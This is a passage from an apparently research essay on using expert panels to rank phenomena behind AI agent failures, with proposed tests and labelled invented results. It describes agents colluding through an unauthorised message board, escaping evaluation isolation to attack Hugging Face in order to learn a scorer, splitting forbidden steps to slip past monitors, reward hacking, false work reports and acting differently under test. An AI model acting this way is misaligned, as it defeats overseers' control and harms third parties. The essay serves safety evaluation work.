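| Start | Vague task description | M / M | H / M |
| Start | Access left open by mistake | H / H | H / H |
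| Middle | Instructions lost over long work | H / H | M / L |
| Middle | Messages from other agents | L / H | L / L |
| Middle | Planted instructions in files or web pages | M / M | M / M |
| Middle | Plain mistakes, such as a wrong file name | M / L | H / H |
| Obstacle | Habits learned from flawed training rewards | H / H | L / L |
| Obstacle | Forbidden step split into harmless-looking pieces | H / M | L / L |
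| Finish | False account of the work | L / L | M / L |
| All | Behaviour that changes under test | H / L | L / L |

Summarization matters because an agent that works for days has to condense its record of earlier events, and the summary can leave out a prohibition. Flawed rewards matter because a model that earned high scores in training by getting past a check may treat a locked file as another obstacle to get past.

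Panel A rates five phenomena as high and Panel B rates four, with three in common. The panels agree on whether a phenomenon is high for 7 of the 10, and we would expect 5 by chance, so Cohen's kappa is 0.40, which is moderate agreement. With only 10 phenomena, one rating can change kappa a lot. If Panel B had also rated the split steps as high, kappa would have been 0.60.

The panels then meet to discuss the large gaps between their ratings. Panel A had pictured an agent working alone, while Panel B had assumed it could start helper agents. The organisers change the scenario to allow helpers, and Panel A raises its rating for messages to high.

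The panels differ on behaviour under test for another reason. Panel B rated it low because noticing a test does not make a real run go wrong, and Panel A rated it high because it could spoil every measurement. Both are right, so the organisers take it out of the ranking and treat it as an error in the tests, much as nuclear engineers treat the distortions of a small test facility. That error applies to every row that remains.

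The panels now agree on 8 of the remaining 9 phenomena, and kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.78. The organisers should publish both values, since only the first measures independent agreement. The panels still disagree on the split steps, so the organisers keep the higher rating, as Hanson and colleagues did for the L-Reactor.

### From ratings to evaluations

Five phenomena are now rated high. Both panels think they understand open access, so it calls for a check of permissions before each run and no research. The other four are important and poorly understood, and each needs its own test:

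- **Lost instructions.** Put the same forbidden file in the agent's way after 1, 10 and 50 hours of work, and compare how often it opens the file.
- **Messages from other agents.** Have a helper claim that the user has approved access to the live system, and compare these runs with runs in which the helper says nothing about it.
- **Habits from flawed rewards.** Compare saved versions of the model from before and after a stage of training with a known scoring fault.
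- **Split steps.** Insert known examples into recordings of ordinary work and count how many the monitor catches. This tests the monitor, so the evaluators also need runs with real obstacles to see how often the agent tries it.

These tests resemble separate-effects tests. To check the ranking, the evaluators also need full runs in a simulated company, first with all five phenomena present and then with one removed or weakened at a time. The results below are also invented.

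| Condition | Runs with an out-of-scope action (invented) | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All five present | 40 of 400 (10%) | – |
| Open access closed | 12 of 400 (3%) | 7 |
| Model from before the flawed training | 16 of 400 (4%) | 6 |
| Limits repeated every hour | 24 of 400 (6%) | 4 |
| Monitor that reads whole sequences of actions | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 2.5 |
| No messages from helpers | 36 of 400 (9%) | 1 |

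In this example, the runs support the high ratings for open access and flawed rewards, though an earlier version of the model probably differs in other ways. The rating for messages remains in doubt because the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 2 percentage points, so a fall of 1 or 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. Messages may hardly matter, or the simulated helpers may rarely have sent anything tempting.

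The work takes a lot of agent time, 7200 days for 2400 runs of three days each. The 10% failure rate is also higher than any company would accept. At a more realistic rate of one in 1000, 400 runs would have a two-in-three chance of showing no failures. Evaluators therefore have to build a simulation with more temptations than ordinary work, and the phenomena may rank differently when there are fewer temptations.

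### Would a panel have foreseen the Hugging Face attack?

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published by METR after an independent investigation, reported that about 1200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

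The invented table includes messages between agents, but it was written with knowledge of the attack, so it doesn't show that a panel would have listed them beforehand. A panel that met in June 2026 would probably have listed two of the factors behind the attack. Developers already knew that training can teach a model to pursue a high score, and a gap in a test environment's containment is an obvious entry.

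It is much more doubtful that the panel would have rated messages as important. The organisers would have told the panel that the agents were isolated, because they were meant to be. Experts who accepted that description would have had no reason to rate messages at all, just as Panel A rated them low when it pictured one agent working alone.

The ranking would improve if the panel rated the scenario's assumptions as well as the phenomena. The assumption that the agents cannot reach one another, for example, would then need an importance rating and a knowledge rating, and someone would have to give the evidence for it. Evaluators could run a small test by telling some agents to try to leave messages for others, though this test might miss a route that 1200 agents working for days could find.

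The attack also exposes a flaw in the figure of merit. If 700 of 1200 agents took part, the chance per run was 58%, but the agents influenced one another, so the evaluation is closer to one run than to 1200. If each agent had acted alone, with a one in 1000 chance of joining such an attack, about one of the 1200 would have joined. A panel should rate the chance per deployment wherever agents could affect each other.

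A chance per run also does not measure how long a breach goes unnoticed. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after the attack ended. Monitoring would rank much higher in a second table that used time to detection as its figure of merit.

### Objections

**Experts get no feedback.** Reactor specialists can compare their predictions with results from test facilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can score forecasts of events such as human-level AI before they happen, and cites a review of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts looked like those of non-experts. This objection is weaker for the worked example, because the evaluators can run its tests within weeks. Each panellist could predict the results beforehand, as answers to the test questions in Cooke's method.

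The organisers should also use the panel's median, which in the 2022 tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical individual. Individuals also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, so the organisers should include such a formula's forecasts alongside the experts'. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk. Accurate predictions about today's agent are therefore weak evidence that a panellist can judge much more capable agents.

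**Phenomena interact.** In the invented results, the five falls add up to 20.5 points, although the starting rate was only 10%. This happens when a breach needs two things at once, such as a bad habit in the agent and an opening it can use, because removing either one prevents the same breach. Interactions can also hide important phenomena, which is more dangerous. If the agent could get out through either of two openings, closing only one would change nothing, so each would look unimportant.

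Panels can rate pairs of phenomena as well as single ones. Five highly rated phenomena form only 10 pairs, and evaluators could remove both members of any pair that worries the panel. But the Hugging Face attack seems to have combined at least three things: interest in the scorer, a way out, and a way to communicate. Pairs would not have covered that combination, so evaluators still need whole runs with nothing removed.

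**New AI models can arrive before a panel reports.** The panel on chromium-coated cladding took about two months from its meeting to its report, longer than the interval between some AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the pace of change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. But much of the table describes the scenario rather than the model, so it would still apply to a new model. The organisers could keep the list of phenomena, reset every knowledge rating to low when a new model arrives, and raise each rating again only after repeating the relevant test.

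Language models might help to redo the ratings quickly, but the evidence on them conflicts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave the questions from SaferAI's pilot to a panel of five simulated experts. Its estimates averaged 12.8 percentage points higher than those of Group A, the more worried human group. In the larger SaferAI study, however, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts gave a lower total risk than people did, with less uncertainty. The *Scalable Delphi* panel ranked the five tasks in the same order as the humans, but that was an easy test because the tasks came in order of difficulty. For now, a simulated panel is more useful for flagging ratings for people to recheck than for setting them.

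**The experts work for the developers.** People who train frontier models know the most about them, but they have an interest in rating phenomena low, or in rating high the problems they can already solve. Excluding them would lose knowledge that nobody else has. It would be better to follow the L-Reactor arrangement and put insiders on one panel and outsiders on the other. Both panels' individual ratings should be public, and someone from neither side should lead the discussion between them.

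Finding enough outsiders may be the harder problem. Murray and colleagues mention a lack of experts who know both AI and the particular risk. In their pilot, 7 of 20 people finished, and at that rate two panels of six would take about 34 invitations. The outsiders would also need to see the developer's test results and records of past failures. Otherwise, their ratings for knowledge would mostly reflect what the developer had chosen to publish.
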